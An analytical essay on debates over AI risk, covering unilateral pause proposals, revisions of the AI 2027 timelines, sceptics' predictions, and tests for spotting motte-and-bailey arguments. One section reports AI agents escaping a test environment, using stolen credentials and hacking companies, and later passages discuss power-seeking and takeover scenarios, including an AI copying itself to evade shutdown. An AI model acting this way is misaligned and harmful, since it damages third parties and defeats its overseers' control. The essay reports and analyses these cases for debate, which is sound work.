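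In November 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accused Alexander of attacking a straw man. Alexander had argued against campaigners who want AI companies to stop unilaterally, whatever their rivals do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) defends a conditional version, in which a company stops training more capable models, moves staff to alignment or product work, and resumes if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. The company would lose less this way than by stopping for good, so a smaller chance of catastrophe could justify it. Irving says Alexander admits deep in his post that he is attacking a weaker version. Zvi notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, so even people who all favour some kind of pause can evidently misread one another.

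### What the 2026 incidents support

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that the agents escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says they hacked at least two companies. Anthropic and Meta later reported incidents of their own.

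These incidents show that AI systems can act outside their authorised limits and do real damage, and that their developers may be slow to notice. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The incidents are direct evidence for one step in the argument for the possibility claim, and they make the serious-chance claim more plausible. They also support the pacing letter's request, since tools for slowing down are more valuable if developers can lose control of the systems they already have.

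The incidents are much weaker evidence for the default claim. The damage was limited, people stopped it, and OpenAI paused some of its training in response. Those who expect gradual progress had predicted that smaller failures would come first and give people a chance to respond. But a more capable system might have hidden what it did, and a successful response to one break-in doesn't show that people will always respond in time.

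Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance that AI is heading for catastrophe, and thinks an incident like this was twice as likely if it is than if it isn't. The incident should raise their estimate to about 18 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the incident would have to be 171 times as likely, which is hard to believe because anyone familiar with computer security would expect some failures either way. The incidents are weaker evidence still for the near-certainty claim, because no superintelligence was involved.

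In September 2026 Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar used the incidents to argue for two different policies. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The incidents support the pause fairly well. The companies had promised to stop or delay work if their safeguards proved inadequate, and a legislator can hold them to that promise without taking a view on extinction. Zvi notes that OpenAI had already invoked its own "critical" threshold for an unreleased model in August and locked that model down, though it did not want an extended pause.

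A permanent ban needs a further argument, because failures in today's systems don't show that nobody will ever be able to build a superintelligence safely. The signatures on the Superintelligence Statement don't show support for a permanent ban either, since the signatories agreed only to a prohibition that governments could one day lift.

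## Have forecasters and sceptics shifted their predictions after the fact?

Both forecasters and sceptics have shifted their predictions, but the forecasters have usually announced it. *AI 2027* is the best-known dated forecast of dangerous AI. Its team moved the dates later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026, and nearly always published the reasons. Among well-known sceptics, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter openly gave up a failed prediction, while Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus mostly kept their conclusions and changed the examples they relied on.

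### The dates in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent within the year. In one ending it destroys humanity. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said the team didn't think there were good scenarios that played events all the way through.

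Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland thought in April 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive by the end of 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists both forecasters' medians, the dates by which each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two rows come from later updates.

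| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again | Slightly earlier again |

In January 2025, two months before *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from 2027 to a later date. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

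Late in 2025, after Kokotajlo moved his timeline to "around 2030", Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House had built policy around a fantasy. He reported that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry about being misled. In January, the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

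Lifland and colleagues replied that journalists had compared two different statistics, the most likely year from an old forecast and the median from a new one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 15 per cent in 2027, 12 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, 8 per cent in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030. If she reports her most likely year first and her median a year later, she will seem to have pushed her forecast back by three years, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

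The correction is fair, but Kokotajlo's median did move later by more than two years. He and his co-authors also admit that they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently. People will remember the year in the title of AI 2027, and the paragraph about uncertainty since added to its foreword came too late for most readers.

Some forecasts changed during 2025 because the forecasters revised their own modelling. Lifland changed his forecast in July after corrections to their model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In December, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, introduced a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. A reader of the January clarification told Lifland and colleagues that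 it would be more interesting to learn which facts or framings they had changed their minds about than to see the dates move.

At least one change was unannounced. In mid-2025 Lifland put a revised version of the timelines model online, and apologised after a critic noticed.

### New evidence and a lower bar

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the "superhuman coder" in the original forecast, as one author had told a reader in January.

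The forecast relies on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

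Kokotajlo and colleagues don't separate the effects of these two changes, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea. It assumes that the horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a steady rate, and that a year has 2,000 working hours.

- With the old numbers, reaching 6,000 hours takes log₂ 6,000 ≈ 12.6 doublings of 5.5 months each, or 69 months.
- With the faster doubling alone, it takes 50 months.
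- With the lower requirement as well, reaching 2,000 hours takes about 11 doublings of 4 months each, or 44 months.

The faster doubling brings the date forward by 19 months and the lower requirement by 6. Applying the lower requirement first changes these figures to 16 and 9, so the lower requirement accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the shift. The authors' model lets growth accelerate, so its dates are earlier than these and the true shares may differ. Lifland's median moved by about as much, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the authors don't mention any cut in his requirement. New evidence was therefore probably the larger cause.

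Even the faster doubling comes partly from a change in method as well as from new evidence about new models. METR had revised its set of tasks, and the trend on the new set was steeper.

Kokotajlo changed his guess about which METR score would indicate an automated coder, but not his definition of one, and he announced the change. But he used Opus 4.6 twice, as a new point on the trend and as his reason for lowering the required score. Lowering a requirement because a machine is impressive is like raising it because a machine has met it, but in the opposite direction. An explanation of the two men's differences, published by the AI Futures Project, gives one possible justification, which is that an AI may only need to handle tasks long enough for it to start improving faster than the tasks get longer. The person giving the explanation didn't fully understand this argument and guessed that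 the biggest remaining difference was "pure vibes".

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If uplift today is *u*, the amount above 1 doubles every 5 months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, then the wait in months is

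5 × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimate of uplift, *u* = 2, gives 21 months, or about May 2028. An Anthropic staff survey suggested an uplift of 4, which gives autumn 2027. He treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, which gives spring 2030. The date still depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date, though the authors admit that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choice of inputs.

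The August update also changed what the authors are forecasting. Their dates now assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, although some of the authors had been assuming the opposite. The new condition is sensible and openly stated, but it makes the forecast harder to refute. If no automated coder exists in 2029, the authors can cite any pause or regulation in the meantime as the reason, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training in the summer of the update. The AI Futures Project had listed no further update by late November 2026.

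By then, "retreat" was out of date. A commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out that its medians lay between the original ones and those of late 2025. Marcus had written that Kokotajlo was "now with me in thinking we probably won't see AGI this decade", but within six months Kokotajlo's median had returned to about mid-2029.

### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, but nearly half of them were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead.

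Their clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They predicted that the best score would rise from 72 per cent to 85 by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. They slightly underestimated revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses made similar errors. They expected 88 per cent on SWE-bench by the end of 2025, when the result was 81, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

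Some of the grades depend on which version of the prediction counts. The forecasters had published a graph of time horizons that contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the model that was supposed to produce that curve. A critic can fairly use the first figure, since the published curve was the one people saw.

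They also had to decide whether the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's Grok chatbot praised Hitler, refuted their prediction that incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 would stop. A footnote in the original had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and Grok's was partly provoked. The exception was already in print, so invoking it is a legitimate clarification. Other predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. One reader pointed out that the authors had predicted companies would update their models "frequently" but had never defined the word.

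In August Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. They disclosed that they had also removed some old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. Their biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. Perhaps they should have, but forecasters whose prediction has just turned out wrong are badly placed to judge whether the measure was at fault.

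### What sceptics said afterwards

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be "of general intelligence". When IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought." People often cite such remarks as moved goalposts, because he stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence once a machine was good at it. But he acknowledged that he had changed his mind, so this is a withdrawn prediction. In 2023 he also said that language models had shaken some of his core beliefs about AI, so he wasn't protecting a fixed conclusion.

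LeCun made a more specific claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that a machine trained on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, ChatGPT could say that the object would move. In a 2024 interview with Fridman, LeCun still argued that text contains too little information about the physical world. His examples were now household robots that can't clear a dinner table and cars that can't learn to drive as quickly as a teenager.

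These are replaced tests. Acting in a kitchen is much harder than answering a question about a table, and LeCun may well be right that language models can't learn to do it from text. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that he still considered them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One wrong example doesn't refute that view, but the example relied on a general inference that language models can't learn what nobody writes down. That inference failed in the case he chose to illustrate it, which is a reason to give it less weight in the new cases.

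Marcus's best-known prediction is the title of his March 2022 essay in *Nautilus*, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Kokotajlo thinks such claims have a terrible track record, according to a summary of an interview with him by Rodriguez and Cox. Marcus can answer that he never predicted an end to rising test scores. He complained in the essay that the measures which improved as models grew did not capture "genuine comprehension". This clarification has a basis in the original text, but the title is much bolder than that passage, and a reader who remembers only the title could reasonably think Marcus has retreated.

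Gary Marcus had published lists of simple questions that language models got wrong, and in 2022 Scott Alexander showed that newer models answered many of them correctly. Marcus replied that companies might have trained on his published examples and that new errors were easy to find. Both points are reasonable, but a critic who can always find another error needs to say in advance how few errors would change his mind.

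Gary Marcus has sometimes made specific predictions with deadlines. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five tasks, including understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, predicting that AI would not manage even three by the end of 2029. In his post about *AI 2027*, he wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. Critics who say he never commits to a prediction are therefore wrong, though he and they may still disagree about what counts as AGI.

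Even an honest forecaster can find a prediction difficult to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a wave of AI proofs, the forecaster decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then looked again and found the result "a bit more ambiguous". The public post includes both changes of mind, so readers can judge for themselves.

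### Harder tests

Introducing a harder test moves the goalposts only if someone uses it to avoid admitting that a claim about the old test was wrong. The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, illustrate this distinction.

In the first version of ARC Prize's test, the solver sees a few coloured grids change according to a hidden rule and applies that rule to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024. ARC Prize responded that passing did not amount to AGI and that a harder version was coming. Although this resembles moving the goalposts, ARC Prize also acknowledged the result as a breakthrough and predicted that o3 would do badly on the next version. It said it would stop making new versions when nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, at which point AGI would have arrived.

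When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, reasoning models scored in single digits. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent. ARC-AGI-3, launched the following month, replaced the puzzles with interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to ARC Prize, the best AI score at launch was 0.5 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent on a set-up with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test, while ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI.

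ARC Prize was consistent, since it had never promised to accept a high score as proof of AGI. A critic who had said in March that no AI would get far with ARC-AGI-3 for years would have to admit the mistake, however badly Astra did on a fourth version. The two September scores also show that a prediction should specify the set-up as well as the test, so that neither side can later pick the score that suits it. A weakness of ARC Prize's stopping rule is that someone who searches long enough may always find another task that is easy for people but not for machines.

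Forecasters need new tests as much as sceptics do. Lifland and Kokotajlo wanted to track several benchmarks that hadn't existed when they wrote *AI 2027*, so they had registered no predictions for them. They also hoped that somebody would create harder benchmarks.

### Experts who commit themselves in advance

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids much of this trouble by recording many people's estimates before the results are known. It surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute defines AGI as a system better than 90 per cent of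 professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Kokotajlo's definition is at least as demanding, so different definitions don't explain why his median is two decades earlier.

In a separate 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute concludes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. These underestimates are a reason to think the panel's dates for AGI are too late, but not a strong reason to prefer Kokotajlo's, since rapid progress on tests doesn't show how soon AI will be able to do whole jobs.

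The table lists the main changes, with paraphrases where there are no quotation marks.

| Claim | Original wording | Revised wording | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo on AGI | "I still have 2027 as my median year" (January 2025) | "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" (November 2025) | Yes |
| Kokotajlo on the task length an automated coder needs | Three years | One year | Yes |
| What the *AI 2027* authors' dates mean | When milestones will arrive, allowing for slowdowns | When they will arrive if nothing but technology limits progress | Yes |
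| Authors' timelines model, mid-2025 | Version published with *AI 2027* | Corrected version with later dates | Not until a critic noticed |
| Hofstadter on chess | Unbeatable programs will have "general intelligence" | "I used to think chess required thought" | Yes |
| LeCun on learning from text | A text-trained model will never learn that the object moves with the table | Language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence | No clear withdrawal of the example |
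| Marcus on deep learning | It "Is Hitting a Wall" | The wall concerns comprehension and reliability | Partly, since the essay already had the narrower claim |
| Planned Obsolescence on mathematics | AI won't get a paper into a top journal in 2026 | Clearly failed, then "a bit more ambiguous" | Yes |

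## How can a reader tell which version of an argument is in use?

A reader can best start by identifying exactly what the speaker wants people to do, then working out how strong a claim about AI would justify it. That claim is the version in use, whatever the speaker says when questioned. Several tests help with this, but all of them can mislead.

### Chappell's two questions

Richard Yetter Chappell, a moral philosopher, uses two questions to identify a real motte-and-bailey. He asks whether the proponent would be satisfied if you accepted the modest claim, and whether the proponent's commitments need the stronger one. The questions come from his defense of effective altruism. He had argued that people should make doing good efficiently one of the projects in their lives, and critics accused him of hiding a more extreme view behind this truism. Chappell replied that he really did want people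 to accept the truism, since most people don't act on it. He calls the critics' move a "schmotte-and-bailey", in which they treat a view that someone has long advocated as a dull motte and invent a bailey to attack.

Chappell also likes utilitarianism, the more demanding theory his critics had in mind. So a person can believe a bold claim without relying on it in an argument.

In disputes over AI, the two questions can give different answers. Suppose Anna thinks extinction is near certain if anyone builds superintelligence, but asks governments only for compulsory testing. A 10 per cent chance of extinction is plenty to justify testing, but she won't be satisfied if you accept that figure, because she thinks it is far too low. Ben says he would be delighted if everyone accepted a 10 per cent chance, but he wants a worldwide ban lasting decades, which by his own reckoning is justified only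 if the chance is above 40 per cent. Anna seems to have the hidden bailey if you ask who would be satisfied, but Ben does if you ask what their demands need.

Checking which version of the argument the demands depend on is more reliable than checking whether the person making them is satisfied, because satisfaction depends on temperament and is easy to fake. Ben may also be satisfied for a bad reason, if he expects people who accept 10 per cent to support his ban without doing the sum. But a reader can only check demands that someone has already made, so this test can't settle a suspicion like Dean Ball's, that a campaign will ask for much more later. The reader has to repeat it whenever the demand grows.

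### Substituting the modest claim

A more mechanical test is to write out the argument, replace the strong claim with the modest one, and see whether the recommendation still follows. For example, someone might argue that "AI will probably kill everyone, so companies should have to test their most capable systems." If "will probably kill" becomes "has a 2 per cent chance of killing", the recommendation still looks sensible. If the recommendation were instead to bomb unlicensed data centres even at the risk of war, the same substitution would make the argument much weaker, which shows that it relies on the strong claim.

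The test also catches changes of subject. In an example from a forum discussion, Alice convinces Bob that AI will have a huge impact on the world. Bob concludes that someone should stop AI from discriminating against people and keep it out of the military. Alice says she is glad he agrees, then has him work on training AI systems from human feedback so that they don't pursue unintended goals. The claim that AI will have a huge impact is a reason to influence AI somehow, but not a reason to choose this research over Bob's own ideas. For that, Alice needs a further claim about unintended goals, which Bob has never heard her defend. Someone replied that it is fine to interest people with a general argument and discuss particular problems afterwards. That seems right, provided they discuss those problems before Bob chooses a career.

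Substitution can fail in three ways. A vague recommendation such as "take the risk seriously" will still follow after almost any substitution. A reader may also make the argument work by unknowingly adding a premise the speaker never mentioned, such as that a catastrophe would prevent trillions of future lives. And if the recommendation still follows, this shows only that the speaker could have argued for it without the strong claim, while the audience may have agreed because they heard the strong claim.

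### The same-speaker rule

To show that someone switched versions, a critic has to cite both the bold and the modest version from the same person or organisation. Neither Chappell's questions nor substitution can show a switch.

Screwtape (2023), in *Mob and Bailey*, illustrates the rule with a conversation about tautologies. Amy doubts that they are useful. Bob replies politely that they help him organise his thoughts, then tells her to go soak her head, then concedes that people should use them more carefully. He seems to be switching between a reasonable position and an obnoxious one. Screwtape then repeats the conversation with the speakers correctly labelled, which shows that Bella said the rude lines and that she and Bob were each consistent throughout. A reader can avoid this confusion by picking one person, asking what that person believes and ignoring everyone else for the moment.

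Online arguments about AI often involve many more people than this. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes a dispute in which three people argue for a bold claim, four for a safe one, and five more for slight variations on each. Each person may be arguing consistently, in which case it doesn't help to tell them to stop equivocating.

A motte-and-bailey accusation against a group can be impossible to disprove. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes a critic who says that the rationalists of LessWrong want to base all thinking on explicit calculation. When a defender produces articles in which rationalists also recommend using emotion and intuition, the critic answers that those are just the motte. The accusation is even harder to answer if some members of the movement do switch between the two claims, because the critic can then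 quote them against members who never have. A commenter on the article proposes that a charge is legitimate only if "the self-same person" shifts between the two claims, either within one work or across several that are meant to be consistent.

That is a little too strict, because different parts of a group can make the bolder and the more modest claims. The same post mentions the youth wings of Finnish political parties, which often say more radical things than the parties do. This is probably partly deliberate, but outsiders can't tell how much. A reader can therefore reasonably treat an organisation's official texts as the words of one speaker. For example, this would include the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and the bolder headline on its press release, but not a supporter's angry post.

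For looser groups, another commenter suggests asking the reasonable member to say publicly that the bold claim is false. If she agrees in private that it is false but will never say so where her allies can read it, suspicion is fair. But silence alone shows little, since nobody has time to correct everyone on their own side.

### Premises with numbers

When a speaker's argument has several steps, numbering them and giving each a probability helps readers tell which version is in use. The best-known attempt is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in 2021. The report covers AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

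| Carlsmith's premise, in brief | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people are able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but are attractive to use anyway | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
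| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 per cent. A critic can say which premise is wrong, and a reader can see that Carlsmith was defending the serious-chance claim, not the default claim. If the first two premises are assumed true, the remaining four multiply to about 10 per cent, which is the fairer figure to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about what happens if anyone builds superintelligence. Someone could give both figures without changing their mind, because only the 10 per cent figure assumes those two premises.

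In May 2022 Carlsmith openly revised his overall estimate, adding a note that it had risen to more than 10 per cent. But readers can't tell from the new total which premises he changed. Doubling the third premise to 80 per cent would give about 10 per cent, and so would raising the third and fifth to 57 per cent each. The first change would mean he thought alignment was much harder than before. The second would mean he thought it was somewhat harder and that people were less likely to contain the damage.

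Lists like this can also distort an argument. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 per cent, so the combined probability tends to fall as the list gets longer. Six steps at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent. If someone splits each step in two and gives each half 90 per cent, the result is 28 per cent, although the argument is the same. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A list also covers only one route to disaster, so Carlsmith's 5 per cent leaves out misuse and war.

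The other distortion is harder to spot, because a word can change meaning between two numbered lines. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces the argument to three claims:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If so, the outcomes it wants will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

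Grace points out that the first claim may be true only in a weaker sense of "goal-directed" than the second needs. She imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans strategy and forecasts the market, but it doesn't invent a technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because it isn't built to behave like that. If a reader gives the first claim 80 per cent with this AI in mind and the second 80 per cent with a relentless maximiser in mind, multiplying them to get 64 per cent doesn't give the probability that both claims are true of the same kind of AI.

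Grace finds a similar shift in the idea that human value is "fragile". Yudkowsky had argued that a future could lose nearly all its value if an AI's goals lacked one component, such as a dislike of boredom. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks terrible too, but programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. People leave things out when they write a list from memory, but that doesn't show that the smaller errors of a trained system would be fatal. A proponent can answer, as Soares answered Barnett, that even small errors are dangerous under powerful optimisation.

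Grace says the gaps may be fillable, and for each one she describes what the world might look like if that gap mattered, so people can compare her descriptions with what happens. But she built her three claims from reading and "countless conversations", so they are her summary of what many people believe. Refuting them does not refute Carlsmith or Bostrom until someone shows that those two writers argued the same way.

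### Restating an opponent's argument

Two popular ways to state an argument fairly before judging it have different purposes. Steelmanning means improving an opponent's argument before answering it. In the ideological Turing test, which Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, you try to state an opponent's view so well that people who hold it take you for one of them.

Steelmanning is the better way to decide what to believe about AI, since the best argument may be one that nobody has made yet, but it is a poor way to find out which argument a campaign relies on. The simplest way to make a claim easier to defend is to hedge it. A charitable reader may therefore replace "AI will kill everyone" with a motte the speaker never offered, "AI could kill everyone", find that reasonable, and go along with a policy that only the original claim would justify.

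The ideological Turing test guards against this, because people who think extinction is near certain would not accept the hedged version as their view. It fails when people prefer a comfortable description of their position. A campaigner for a long ban might accept "AI is risky and we should be careful" as a summary, though it doesn't support the ban. The result also depends on who judges, since Christiano may accept a statement that Yudkowsky rejects. Including the recommendation in the statement helps: "You want a worldwide ban because you think catastrophe is the likely default, and at 5 per cent you wouldn't want one." A proponent who rejects that sentence has to say which part is wrong.

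Arguments against the AI risk case deserve the same care. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt three objections as numbered premises because academics had hardly examined them. The objections appear mostly in newspapers and interviews.

Swoboda and colleagues call one of the three the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human carelessness, folly or malice, which people have good reason to reduce anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who each work responsibly, but whose results are dangerous when someone combines them. A defender of the argument can reply that failing to coordinate is also a human frailty. Applying the substitution test to this critics' argument shows the problem with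 that reply. If every technological disaster counts as human frailty, the premise is trivially true, and it no longer supports the conclusion, because people might have to study superintelligence to learn which frailties matter.

Swoboda and colleagues handle the Distraction Argument less well. This is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does today. They break it into four alleged effects, such as extra investment in AI, and ask whether each exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They call the argument largely unsupported, while accepting that some distraction is possible, so their objections do little against a critic who claimed only some distraction. The conclusion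 in their formal statement of the argument is only that the discourse "distracts", which doesn't separate this critic from one who thinks governments are neglecting present harms because of that discourse.

The third objection is that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues assembled it from separate remarks by critics. Pinker said that people should simply not build a doomsday computer. Blake Richards and his co-authors said that a superintelligence would depend on humans for chips and energy. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said that people would notice and switch the computers off, though by 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could copy itself or hack its way to resources, and that before one exists, people may fail to recognise the danger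 or to cooperate. The possible failure to cooperate is a good reason to doubt that people *will* stop a dangerous AI, but the conclusion they wrote for the critics was only that people *can* stop one.

They say they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and do not attribute any of the complete arguments to anyone. This is a legitimate way to test an idea, but nobody can cite their paper to show that Pinker or Schmidt made a particular mistake. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so it would be good to know whether the critics recognise their own arguments in these versions.

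### Which arguments people hold

Surveys could show which arguments people rely on, but the existing ones do this only roughly. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, ac and jonasschuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, partly because of the confusion over arguments that Adamczewski and others had described. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Seventy-five researchers replied.

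| Scenario | Median probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly takes over, as in *Superintelligence* | 10–12.5% |
| Many influence-seeking AIs fail together (Christiano's faster story) | 10–12.5% |
| AIs pursue what is easy to measure (Christiano's slower story) | 10–12.5% |
| War made worse by AI | 10–12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse | 10–12.5% |
| Something else | 20% |

The researchers disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave 70 per cent or more. The median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Adding the medians also doesn't give the median total. For the three scenarios about misaligned AI, the medians sum to 30 to 37.5 per cent, but when Clarke and colleagues added up each person's own figures, the median total was 50 per cent. A critic who refutes the single hostile AI scenario has therefore answered a concern that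 researchers took seriously, but that was a small part of the worry for most of them.

Sixty-nine per cent said they had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since entering the field. This fits the view that the reasons had shifted, although Clarke and colleagues warn that some researchers may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. Every question assumed a catastrophe, so someone who put the total risk at 1 per cent could have given the same answers as someone who put it at 90 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether anyone held the default claim.

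In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader complained that one question combined the danger of using too much AI with the danger of using too little. One of the researchers agreed that it did, but defended the question by saying that humanity could avoid both dangers by making different decisions. But the two dangers call for opposite policies, so an answer to the combined question doesn't support either policy.

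The public's reasons are even harder to identify. In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans on ten arguments for AI risk, as Grace describes in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated again. Some instead read a dummy argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music. In the main poll, 65 per cent didn't change their estimate, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it.

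The argument about music came third for how compelling people found it, but third from last for raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. So people may call an argument compelling without basing their opinion on it. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter suggested this was because it mentioned experts who gave figures like 5 per cent, when the average participant had started at 24 per cent. If that is right, hearing a modest claim made some people less worried.

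AI Impacts also invited its readers to vote on the ten arguments, and some had trouble answering. One reader couldn't tell whether the poll was about existential risk being possible or likely. He assumed "likely" and often voted no, but a reader with the same beliefs who assumed "possible" could have voted yes. On LessWrong, where AI Impacts posted the same list, a commenter who was worried about AI said that none of the ten arguments explained that worry very well. When asked for a reason, the commenter mentioned, among other things, an AI persuasive enough to take over institutions.

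The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a long discussion among 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the danger. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning events in the next few years that would change their minds. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent, and many participants didn't attribute their change to the arguments.

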